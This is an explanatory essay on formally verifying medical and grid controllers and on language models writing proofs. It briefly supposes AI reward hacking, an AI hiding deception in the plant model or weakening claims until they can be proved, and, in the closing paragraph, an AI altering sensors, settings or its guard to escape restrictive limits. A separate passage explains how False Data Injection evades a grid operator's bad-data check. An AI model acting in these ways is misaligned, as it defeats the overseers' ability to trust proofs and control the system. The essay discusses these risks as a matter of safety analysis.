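Some recent systems check each insulin dose that a learned controller proposes. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), a network forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes, and a safety gate reduces or rejects doses that could lower glucose too far. The gate sets its safety margin by conformal calibration, a statistical method based on the errors in earlier forecasts. The margin may be too small for a patient unlike those in the earlier data, and the forecast covers only part of the hours during which a dose acts.

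The guard in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also predicts the effect of each dose, because fixed rules often miss insulin stacking. It penalises any dose predicted to take glucose outside a range somewhat narrower than 70 to 180. Both guards depend on a learned model of the patient, so neither is the independent, verified guard required by the Simplex argument.

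*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) uses fixed rules instead. A large language model proposes doses, and a separate program caps the total active insulin. For example, the program may block extra doses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. The paper calls this formal safety verification, but the rules limit doses. Showing that glucose stays above 70 would take a further proof about the patient. A patient at 100 whose glucose is falling by 2 a minute reaches 70 in 15 minutes, and blocking new doses doesn't stop the insulin already in the body.

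### An antibiotic controller proved for unlimited time

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) give a more complete proof about a neural network, though for a different drug. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. Their network has 192 hidden units and calculates a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They trained it on simulated data for 50 virtual patients.

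The network must satisfy one condition, which is that the current concentration plus the new dose's own peak never exceeds the limit. If the limit is 20 and the concentration is 12, the dose may add at most 8. Doses are far enough apart for each to pass its peak before the next, so the drug already in the blood only declines, and the total stays within 20 however long the treatment lasts. As with the car in a crosswind, Vehicle connects Marabou's check of the network to a proof in Rocq that the condition is sufficient.

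The proof assumes exact values for how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and for the volume through which it spreads. If that volume is 20 per cent smaller than assumed, a dose meant to raise the drug's concentration by 8 units raises it by 10. These values can also change during treatment, because vancomycin can damage the kidneys, which remove it from the body.

The work has other gaps. As printed, the theorem's total counts only the controller's doses, not any drug already in the blood at the start, though this looks easy to fix. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for most severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues prove only an upper limit, which a network that gave almost no antibiotic could satisfy, and they haven't evaluated how well the network treats patients.

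### What the FDA asks for

In its account of its infusion-pump research, the FDA says its oversight has focused on how manufacturers develop software and test the finished system. It concedes that a good development process is only indirect evidence of good software, and that comprehensive testing is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. It encourages verified models and automated code analysis as research and useful tools, but not as requirements.

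For devices that contain AI, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report how well the model works for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor it in use. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

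The FDA's guidance on AI and on these plans doesn't require a formal proof, but a manufacturer could include one as supporting evidence. For instance, a plan could allow a retrained dosing network into use only if it passes the same verifier check as the original. The check would catch a network that had started to break its dose limit. It wouldn't show that the patient's constants were right, so the manufacturer would still need clinical data.

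In 2008 the FDA agreed that developers of insulin controllers could replace animal tests with a diabetes simulator, a mathematical model of patients from the universities of Virginia and Padua. They still had to run trials on people.

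## Can frontier AI write the models and the proofs?

Formal methods have stayed rare largely because specialists have to write the models, invariants and proofs. The seL4 proof took 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, verifying a million lines, a small part of the software in a modern car, would take about 2,900 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher because, as Ammann notes in ARIA's 2026 thesis, proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

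Proving claims about physical systems also takes expert time. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) includes an anecdote about an expert who took three days to prove one claim about a nuclear plant's coolant system. In the paper's experiments, the language model GPT-5 found a proof of the same claim in 47 minutes, for about seven dollars.

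### An untrusted prover and a trusted checker

ARIA and others now propose a division of labour in which a language model searches for the proof, a small trusted program checks it, and people audit the plant model and the specification. The search can use any method, including guesswork, because a proof is accepted only if every step passes the check. Zheng and colleagues call the procedure "propose-verify-refine". When a check fails, the language model receives the counterexample or the failed step and tries again.

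In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple points out that proofs also help in training AI. A system rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. This is much harder with a proof, because a proof has to cover every case.

But the checker finds errors only in the proof, not in the model. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car can stop in time, and the AI writes a model in which the car brakes at 8 m/s² when the real figure is 5. From 20 m/s, the car in the model stops in 25 metres, while the real one needs 40. The checker will accept the proof because every step follows correctly from the model. An AI trying to deceive its users would therefore have far more scope to do so in the model than in the proof.

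Ammann accepts that trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search. She leaves open how much of the work AI can do, since that still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

### Proofs in KeYmaera X

The five problems that Kabra and colleagues set GPT-5 were all too hard for the automation built into KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for hybrid systems. GPT-5 first analysed the problem and then proposed a proof script. KeYmaera X ran the script, GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong, and the cycle repeated. Each problem got two batches of four parallel attempts, with a limit of $12 per batch:

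| Problem | Cost of each batch | Time for each batch |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant in a nuclear plant | $6.90, $5.80 | 47 min, 40 min |
| Train with air brakes | $7.00, $5.20 | 44 min, 31 min |
| Predators and prey in a forest | $12.00 (no proof), $3.60 | 93 min, 28 min |
| Temperature of a chemical reaction | $2.00, $3.70 | 17 min, 32 min |
| Van der Pol oscillator | $3.30, $5.50 | 27 min, 41 min |

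GPT-5 proved all five. When it received the full record of earlier attempts instead of its own summaries, it proved only two.

In the forest problem, a forestry department must keep the deer and wolf populations above a minimum. It can add animals whenever it gets funding, but nobody knows when that will be. The equations have a balance point at which neither population changes. If this point is 500 deer and 20 wolves, and the forest now has 450 deer and 16 wolves, the department adds 50 deer and 4 wolves. In the model, both populations then stay constant however late the next funding comes. GPT-5 turned this idea into a 49-line script that covers every permitted value of the birth and death rates.

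The proof is correct, but the strategy requires the department to reach the balance exactly. If the department miscounted, the populations would rise and fall in cycles. There might be 510 deer when the next funding arrives, and the department can only add animals.

In a harder task, Kabra and colleagues removed some of the starting assumptions and asked for a control rule together with the conditions under which it works. Their system solved four of the five problems with a limit of $10 per problem, while the best previous tool solved none. Without the initial planning step, the system produced verified rules for three problems, but one was not the rule the instructions had asked for. The theorem prover accepted it because it was provably safe.

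Five problems, chosen by the team that built the system, are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. But the results do show that a language model can find proofs about how nonlinear systems behave over unlimited time, which reachability tools rarely produce.

### Invariants and barrier functions

There is more evidence for barrier functions. In *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), a language model is shown barriers that worked for similar systems and proposes one for the system at hand. Automatic solvers then either confirm it or return a counterexample. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader set of problems that includes Lyapunov functions. If its solvers can't settle a condition, a language model tries to prove it in Lean, a proof assistant.

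| Experiment | Problems | Solved with one proposal | Solved with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 41 | 90 |
| Taheri and colleagues, GPT-4o | 100 | 17 | 46 |
| Cao and colleagues | 105 | 63 | 81 |

Some of these problems are much easier than those posed by real plants. In one of Taheri and colleagues' examples, the state shrinks to a hundredth of its size at every step. In another, each of the four state variables has its own actuator of unlimited strength. The ten problems that Claude Sonnet 4 failed to solve combine trigonometric and exponential terms in complex ways. Even when it proposed a barrier for such a system, the solvers often ran out of time.

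Cao and colleagues added systems with more variables and limits on the controls. Their method solved 66 of 80 problems from earlier papers, but only 8 of the 14 large ones they built. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) also reports less success on larger systems. Its specially trained language model found barriers for 82 per cent of systems with two variables and 50 per cent of those with five. FOSSIL 2.0, which trains a new neural network for each system, found them for 95 and 24 per cent respectively. Language models therefore seem to scale better than some older methods, but nobody has shown that they can handle a grid with thousands of variables.

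In an example from Cao and colleagues, the proof assistant Lean verified a condition that four solvers couldn't. The language model proposed a circle as the barrier for a system with two variables, and the last condition was that every trajectory on the circle moves inward. The equations contain a cosine, which two of the solvers don't support. Another solver needed limits on the variables that the problem didn't provide, and the last ran out of time. On its third attempt, the language model proved the condition in Lean, using the fact that 1 + cos x is never negative.

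However, only part of the result relies on Lean's small trusted core. The 81 solved problems involved 296 separate conditions, and the automatic solvers, which are much larger programs, settled 253 of them.

### Models and specifications

Models are harder to evaluate than proofs, because the same situation has many correct descriptions. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) used 20 difficult undergraduate problems about motion. The language model had to write each situation as a hybrid game, a hybrid program in which two players make the choices. Software then checked whether the textbook answer followed from the game.

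OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70 per cent of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45 per cent and GPT-4o on 20 per cent, counting the best of five attempts. Most of the six problems that o3 failed were too complex for the checking program, so some of its models of them may have been right. But the test requires a known answer. An engineer with five different models of a new water plant has no such answer and would have to choose between the models by comparing their predictions with measurements.

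*PAT-Agent* (2025) reports better results for models written for a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states. It reports successful verification on all 40 of its tasks, but how much that shows depends on which properties the program checked.

Language models are now the most common tool for translating ordinary English into temporal-logic specifications, and they outperform earlier neural networks, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). But most of this research concerns statements that are either true or false, such as "the door is open". *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that this work usually leaves out measured quantities, physical units and numerical thresholds, which a specification for a physical plant needs.

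Suppose a grid operator asks for the frequency to "recover within ten seconds" after a fault. A translator might write that whenever the frequency is below 49.5 hertz, it must reach 49.5 within the next ten seconds. A grid that touched 49.5 for an instant every nine seconds and was otherwise below it would satisfy that formula. The operator presumably wanted the frequency to stay at or above 49.5 after recovering, so the formula needs another condition. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that a generated formula can be valid in form and still misrepresent the requirement, omit an important exception or add an assumption that the physical system doesn't support.

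### How far do results in mathematics and software carry over?

Language models have a stronger record in pure mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked proofs for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have improved greatly since. In software, Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The experiment did not involve proving the software correct, and she argues that verification has not kept pace.

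Language models' skill at proving inequalities transfers well to cyber-physical systems, because the conditions on a proposed barrier function are ordinary mathematics. Cao and colleagues could use Lean's existing library of theorems. That skill transfers less well to writing proof scripts for KeYmaera X, because the internet contains few examples for a model to learn from.

AI progress on Olympiad problems and program verification carries over least to modeling the plant. An Olympiad problem comes with an agreed statement, and a program is already a mathematical object that a proof can refer to. Kabra and colleagues observe in the kinematics paper that for a physical system, somebody has to create that object first. Better theorem provers won't reveal that a model has the wrong braking rate. However, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 all date from 2025, so current AI models would probably score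 higher on the same tests.

### What an auditor has to look for

A specification is *vacuous* if it holds for reasons unrelated to safety. In an example from the kinematics paper, an object covers half of a distance at speed v₀, then spends half of the remaining time at v₁ and half at v₂. If these speeds are 10, 20 and 40 m/s, its average speed is 15 m/s. The first version of the model lets a player choose how long each phase lasts, and allows zero. If the player picks zero for every phase, the object covers no distance, so any average speed fits, even 1,000 m/s.

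Kabra and colleagues corrected this by setting the distance in advance, but their check still failed because the textbook formula needs unstated assumptions, including that the distance isn't zero and that v₀ is positive. Writing the problem formally exposed both faults, but only because the program had an expected answer to compare with.

Assumptions can also contradict one another. Suppose a proof about a car that brakes at 5 m/s² assumes a speed of at least 20 m/s, an obstacle at most 30 metres away, and enough room to stop. The car needs at least 40 metres to stop, so no state satisfies all three assumptions. The theorem then holds for every controller, including one that always accelerates. An auditor can catch this by using a solver to look for a state that meets every assumption. Checking the assumptions against recorded states of the physical system is a better test, because consistent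 assumptions may still hold only when the car is parked.

Finding one such state doesn't show that the model can run from it. Kabra and colleagues note that changing "at most" to "less than" can leave a model with no runs at all. So the auditor should also ask for an example run that does something useful, such as reaching a destination. The auditor can also test the proof by deliberately adding an error to the model, such as a brake pedal that accelerates the car. If the safety proof still succeeds, it doesn't depend on the brakes working.

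The third danger is that a person or program weakens the claim until it can be proved. Researchers did this openly long before they used language models. Some tools ignore a small region around the resting point, accept a condition that holds only to within a tolerance, or replace a sine with a polynomial. The approximation x − x³/6 is very accurate for small angles, but at 3 radians it gives −1.5 when the sine is 0.14. Taheri and colleagues' verifier also uses such approximations when a solver can't handle the original function.

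Five earlier tools had certified 19 of 51 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of those certificates passed when Cao and colleagues restored the exact conditions. Their own method keeps the theorem's statement fixed and lets the language model write only the proof. It rejects any proof that contains a placeholder for a missing step or adds an axiom.

Fixing the statement works when people have written it. If the AI also chooses the starting conditions, as in the control-rule task with GPT-5, it can make the problem easier by excluding difficult states. Similarly, when the task is to find a region that the plant never leaves, Cao and colleagues check whatever region the language model proposes and don't try to make it large. An auditor would want to know how much of the plant's normal operation the region covers.

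AI can produce models faster than people can read them, so ARIA is funding work led by HASH on tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann adds that a regulator who receives a proof from a supplier also needs reason to believe that it is about the installed system. A second AI could write its own specification from the same requirements, and a prover could look for cases where the two specifications differ. This would catch slips, but not an ambiguity that both AIs misread in the same way.

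### Verify the tractable parts first

In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues advise researchers to order the work by how easily they can check the results. They think the field should ask how far it can extend the area where people explicitly specify and independently check correctness, rather than how large an AI model it can verify.

The work would start with tasks where a program can check the answer, such as proposing invariants, checking specifications for consistency, verifying small guards and translating code with a proof that its meaning is unchanged. Proofs that combine many components would come next, followed by whole closed loops whose assumptions a monitor checks during operation. Direct verification of AI models would come last, starting with small models that serve as guards before moving to large ones.

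They also want each generated requirement to come with a record of its source, its assumptions and the checks it has passed. If a traffic rule changes, engineers could then find every test, proof and monitor that depends on it.

The experiments support this order, because language models do best when a checker reports exactly what is wrong. Cao and colleagues gave their system 26 failed Lean proofs to repair. It repaired one when given only the fact that a proof had failed, and 21 when also given the type of error, its location and what remained to be proved. No program can produce an equally precise error message for an exception missing from the specification, so finding such exceptions still depends on people who know the plant.

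## How can anyone know that the model matches the physical system?

A safety proof shows that every trajectory of the model meets the specification. For the proof to cover the physical system, every trajectory of the plant must also be a trajectory of the model. No proof can establish this, because it is a claim about the plant, which people can check only by measuring. An engineer can derive the room's heating equation from a more detailed model of heat flow, but then the detailed model has to match the room.

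The model doesn't have to match the plant exactly, though. The thermostat's proof allows any outside temperature from −10 to 10 degrees, so it remains valid in a town where the temperature stays between 0 and 5. Extra behaviour in the model only makes the proof harder. A mismatch is dangerous when the plant can behave in ways the model leaves out.

### Where models go wrong

| Source of mismatch | Example in the heated room | What could reveal it |
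|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The walls lose heat faster than assumed | Measuring how fast the room cools |
| Omitted dynamics | The radiator stays hot after the heater switches off | Recording the temperature just after switch-off |
| Unknown component setting | A cut-out stops the heater after two hours at full power | The manufacturer's documents, or a very cold night |
| Wear | Limescale weakens the heater over ten years | Repeating the measurements every year |
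| Human behaviour | Someone leaves a window open | A sensor on the window |
| Attack | Someone feeds the controller false temperatures | A thermometer that the attacker can't reach |

Wrong parameters are the easiest to deal with, at least in a plant that varies less than patients do, because engineers can calculate how wrong a parameter can be before the proof fails. On the coldest night, the room at 18 degrees loses 28k degrees an hour, where k is the rate in the equation, and the heater adds 8. The proof holds for any k below 0.286, which is 43 per cent above the assumed 0.2. Engineers can't do this calculation for the cut-out, because no number in the equation represents it.

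### Enlarging the model until it covers the data

Conformance testing compares a model with recordings of the plant. In the approach that *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes, engineers adjust the model's uncertainty until its reachable set contains every measurement. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the work into three steps:

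1. Write an ordinary model that makes a single prediction.
2. Add uncertain terms to it, such as an unknown error in each reading, without yet setting their limits.
3. Calculate the limits that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while still covering every recording.

If the room's model predicts 20 degrees and three recordings show 19.8, 20.1 and 20.4, an error term of ±0.4 covers them all. The engineers then redo the safety proof with the larger uncertainty.

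Lützow and colleagues tried this on a car brake on a test bench. In each test, the brake slowed the equivalent of a car from 100 km/h with the same commanded pressure, and they recorded pressure and torque for 1.5 seconds. The eight tests differed in temperature and in whether the brake surface had been dry, wet or corroded. They set the limits from six tests, and the resulting reachable sets also contained the other two.

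They then doubled a gain in the software that controls the brake pressure. In a ninth test, the pressure rose faster than before, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the brake left the old reachable set. This small software change had invalidated the model, and they needed the new measurement to see by how much. To cover it, they had to raise one limit from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73.

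The method also comes with a statistical guarantee. The expected probability that the model covers a new test is at least

1 − (number of limits) / (number of tests + 1)

With six limits and six tests, the guarantee is only 14 per cent. Reaching 99.9 per cent would take 5,999 tests, and reducing the chance of a miss to one in a billion would take about 6 billion. The new test must also resemble the old ones, so the brake's guarantee doesn't extend to a different pressure command. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need far more tests with more varied commands.

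They also prove that if each component's model covers that component, the combined model covers the combined system, even with feedback between the parts. A supplier could therefore deliver a tested model with each brake unit. But the formula has to include the limits of all the parts. When Lützow and colleagues joined separate models of the hydraulics and the friction, they had 21 limits and eight tests, for which the formula gives a negative number and so provides no guarantee.

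This kind of conformance is the weakest of three that *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) compares. It considers each moment separately, which is enough for a limit on temperature or distance, but not for a requirement that a value never changes. For example, a model might allow a value only to stay at 0 forever or at 1 forever, while the plant's value alternates between 0 and 1. The model allows the plant's value at every moment and satisfies the requirement, but the plant violates it. Requirements that link several moments may need trace conformance, in which the model can reproduce each recording from start to finish.

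### Statistical guarantees when conditions change

Data-driven reachability estimates reachable sets directly from recordings of the plant's behaviour, without a model. It needs some other assumption, such as a limit on how sharply that behaviour can vary between similar states, because otherwise the recordings would not limit what the plant could do in unrecorded states.

Conformal prediction needs even less knowledge of the physics. Suppose engineers predict a car's stopping distance, record 99 stops and rank the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the next error has at least a 95 per cent chance of being 1.8 metres or less. This follows because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The argument relies on the stops being *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same results is equally likely. Lützow and colleagues' guarantee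 depends on the same assumption.

The coverage guarantee fails if the weather changes. If a tenth of later stops are on ice, where the error always exceeds 1.8 metres, coverage falls from 95 per cent to 85.5 per cent. On an icy day it is zero. Engineers who know how much more common ice has become can give their icy recordings more weight, if they have any. Adaptive methods instead widen the margin after each miss, which brings the long-run miss rate back to about 5 per cent even if conditions keep changing. That works for forecasting electricity demand, but in a car each of those misses may be a crash.

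*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes predicting what will probably happen from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Recordings of human operators help mostly with the first. A new controller can itself change the conditions by taking the plant into states that the old one avoided. A learned controller makes this worse if it searches the model for the plan that scores best, since some plans score well only because the model is wrong about them. Even if the model is wrong in one state in a thousand, such a controller may spend much of its time in those states. The recordings should therefore come from the plant under the controller that engineers want to certify, starting with wide safety margins.

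### Checking the model while the plant runs

Mitsch and Platzer introduced ModelPlex, the tool behind Justified Speculative Control, in 2014. Its monitor for the equations of motion checks whether any run of the model leads from one measurement of the plant to the next. In differential dynamic logic, this is a claim of the form ⟨α⟩φ. The theorem prover reduces it to arithmetic, which the car's computer evaluates at each step.

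For a car whose brakes should slow it by 4 to 6 m/s², part of the monitor is

v − 6t ≤ v₁ ≤ v − 4t

where v is the earlier speed, v₁ the later one and t the time between them. A car that brakes from 20 m/s should be doing between 19.4 and 19.6 after a tenth of a second. If the road is icy and the brakes manage only 1 m/s², the speed is 19.9 and the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor may detect a mismatch too late, because it checks only the parts of the model that affect the plant's current behaviour. The proof requires only 50 metres of clear road, but the car takes about 200 metres to stop on ice. Until the driver brakes, the monitor can't detect the ice, because a car rolling at a steady speed behaves the same on ice as on a dry road. A gentle test of the brakes at 0.5 m/s² wouldn't reveal the ice either.

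Measurement errors delay the alarm further. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.3 m/s, the monitor must widen its limits by 0.6 m/s, and it may need 0.4 seconds of braking to detect the ice. The car covers about 8 metres in that time. Monitoring is therefore better suited to slow changes such as wear, which a regular brake test can catch long before the brakes become too weak.

### The setting missing from South Australia's models

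AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report from Australia's electricity market operator, describes a blackout in which an unknown component setting played a central part. Tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, and the grid's voltage dipped six times within 90 seconds. Wind turbines can "ride through" such a dip by staying connected and then returning to normal output. The turbines could withstand any one of the six dips.

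Many turbines, however, also counted the dips. If the count within two minutes passed a pre-set limit, the turbine disconnected, stopped or cut its output. The outputs below are from the last seven seconds before the state lost its main link to the rest of the grid:

| Limit in two minutes | Wind farms | Ride-throughs that day | Output at start | Output at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 226 MW | 28 MW |
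| 5 | 3 | 6 | 191 MW | −3 MW |
| 10 (Waterloo wind farm) | 1 | 6 | 97 MW | 71 MW |

The eight wind farms with the lower limits, and a ninth that recovered slowly from each dip for a different reason, lost a total of 456 MW. Imports from the neighbouring state of Victoria rose to fill the gap, and 0.7 seconds later a protection system cut the overloaded link. Frequency then fell too fast for automatically disconnecting customers to stop it, and 850,000 customers lost power. In AEMO's simulations, South Australia stays connected to Victoria if the wind farms keep running.

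AEMO hadn't known about the counters, because none of the simulation models it had received from wind farms included them. It usually checked those models against recorded responses to real faults, and nobody had reported turbines failing after repeated dips. Conformance testing on the same recordings would have missed the counters too. Deliberate tests are rare because causing faults on a live grid puts the supply at risk.

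A hybrid automaton could include the counter with only one extra variable and one guard, but the modellers didn't know that they had to add it. The omission wasn't a fluke, since protection settings also mattered in the Iberian blackout of 2025.

The energy company AGL responded that its wind farms had performed according to their design, the official performance standards and their licences. AEMO's account is consistent with this, because the standards had no rule that would have prevented the loss. The loss fits what Bloomfield and Rushby call a system failure, in which the components meet their requirements but their interaction causes harm. They say such failures often come from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly.

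Wind farm operators soon raised the limits. In March 2017, turbines with new settings rode through three severe faults in two seconds. But when AEMO published its final report, it still didn't know how many dips three other wind farms could withstand.

### Sixteen bugs at the edges of verified software

Software proofs fail in a similar way. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three came with machine-checked proofs, and the team found 16 bugs:

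| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One system, Chapar, used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers communicated over a connection that can duplicate or lose messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. In another system, Verdi, the server assumed each request would arrive in one piece, and it crashed when a request arrived in two.

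Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. So the proofs eliminated the type of error they covered. The remaining bugs were in interface components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so testing can be concentrated there. The team built a test program that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They warn against generalising from three research prototypes, but the result supports using the effort a proof saves to test its assumptions.

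### False readings that satisfy the equations

Grid operators can't measure every voltage and phase angle directly, so they estimate the grid's state from many meters. Under the DC approximation, the readings z depend on the unknown angles x through

z = Hx + e

where the matrix H contains the properties of the lines and e is measurement error. The operator's software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. If the leftover error, z − Hx̂, is too large, it assumes that a meter is faulty.

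Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 how an attacker can evade this check. The attacker chooses any false change c in the state and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate then moves to x̂ + c, and the leftover error is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before the attack.

Suppose three meters measure the flow on a line with a limit of 100 MW, and the true flow is 120 MW. If an attacker changes one reading to 80, the best estimate is about 107 MW. The false reading is then 27 MW from the estimate, and the software raises an alarm. If the attacker changes all three to 80, the readings agree and there is no alarm. A controller proved to keep the flow below 100 MW might then send more power down the overloaded line. A ModelPlex monitor wouldn't flag the false readings if they were consistent with the model's equations, because it checks the readings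 against those equations. The grid still obeys the laws of physics, but it isn't in the state that the readings describe.

This attack works only if the attacker knows H and controls enough meters. To rule it out, the operator has to protect a set of meters whose readings alone determine the whole state. One meter is enough for the single line, but a national grid has thousands of unknown angles. The operator also has to know which equipment an attacker could reach. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, observe that AI security research often assumes transparent models and attackers with limited powers, while infrastructure operators have to work with old equipment and components they can't inspect.

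### Dickson's case against formal guarantees

The general argument against relying on proofs is most explicit in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a response to Tegmark and Omohundro and to Dalrymple and colleagues. It has five parts:

1. Proofs apply to symbols. At best, they can give guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.
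2. The most serious AI threats are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes, while predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating trillions of more complex cells for years.
3. Nobody can measure the starting state. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes of data.
4. AI will help with proofs well before it can supply the missing models, which decades of expert work haven't produced.
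5. Someone who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them.

Dickson also gives the example of NASA engineers, who formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but whose proof covered only bugs in the code. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even a perfect proof would leave the other 80 per cent. He argues that if guarantees about physical behaviour were practical, someone would already have produced some, given their commercial value.

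That last point is weaker than it looks, because the effort proofs require has been a major obstacle and AI is now reducing it. A reader commenting on the essay also objects that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the original one. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. That might require a list of forbidden sequences but not a simulated human body.

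### Edward Lee on models and determinism

A model is deterministic if its starting state and inputs allow only one behaviour. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that determinism is a property of models, and that calling a physical system deterministic means that a deterministic model describes it well.

*Plato and the Nerd* (2017) argues that a scientist's model is at fault when it disagrees with the object of study, whereas an engineer's product is at fault when it disagrees with its design. The transistors in a computer chip are messy physical objects, but manufacturers make them follow a deterministic logical design with extremely few errors. So engineers can sometimes remove a mismatch by changing the physical system instead of the model. If a proof assumes that the pressure in a tank never exceeds 10 bar, they can fit a relief valve that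 opens at 9 bar.

Lee also showed in 2016 that determinism has limits in models that combine smooth motion with sudden events. If two balls of different weights hit a third at the same instant, the result can depend on which collision the model handles first, and there is no physical reason to prefer either order. A safe model therefore has to allow both outcomes. The proofs in this field can accommodate this because they already work with sets of possible behaviours rather than a single exact prediction.

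### Which objections apply to engineered plants?

Dickson's point that proofs are about symbols is true of every plant, but it is less damaging where engineers can over-approximate the plant's behavior. A proof about a braking car needs two numbers for the car's state and a lower limit on its braking, not the position of every atom in the brake pads. The objections about complexity and starting data have little force for tanks, generators and trains on closed tracks. They have much more force for viruses and misinformation, where nobody can state limits that are both believable and tight enough to prove anything. A self-driving car is in between, because its brakes are easy to model but pedestrians and camera images aren't.

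Restricting the conditions in which a system may operate, as researchers have proposed for cars, also helps, but only if the system can detect that it is about to leave those conditions and can still act safely. For example, a water tank's controller can close the valve when a sensor fails, but a car that detects ice halfway through braking has no comparable safe action.

A proof may describe a different machine from the one installed, and this objection applies fully to engineered plants. In South Australia, the installed wind turbines differed from the grid operator's models. Dickson concludes that physical guarantees would need intensive and continuous inspection, which is a reasonable demand for infrastructure. A grid operator can require wind farms to declare their protection settings and can check them, whereas a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer it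 runs on.

AEMO relied on simulations, performance standards and past records, not proofs, and still went wrong because of the missing counter. Without proofs, operators would have the same models and a less thorough check of what follows from them. But this argument for proofs holds only if operators keep their tests and safety margins. If they run a line closer to its limit because of a proof, an error in the model becomes more dangerous than before. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one of several methods but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim. It is defensible to claim that a controller never overloads the line if specified settings and readings are correct, but not that the grid is provably safe.

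Attackers are the hardest case because, unlike weather and wear, they look for gaps in the model. A capable AI might do the same if it finds its permitted actions too restrictive. If it can change meter readings or protection settings, it can act in ways the proof doesn't cover. A guarantee against such an AI therefore also requires evidence that it is kept away from the sensors, the settings and the guard itself.
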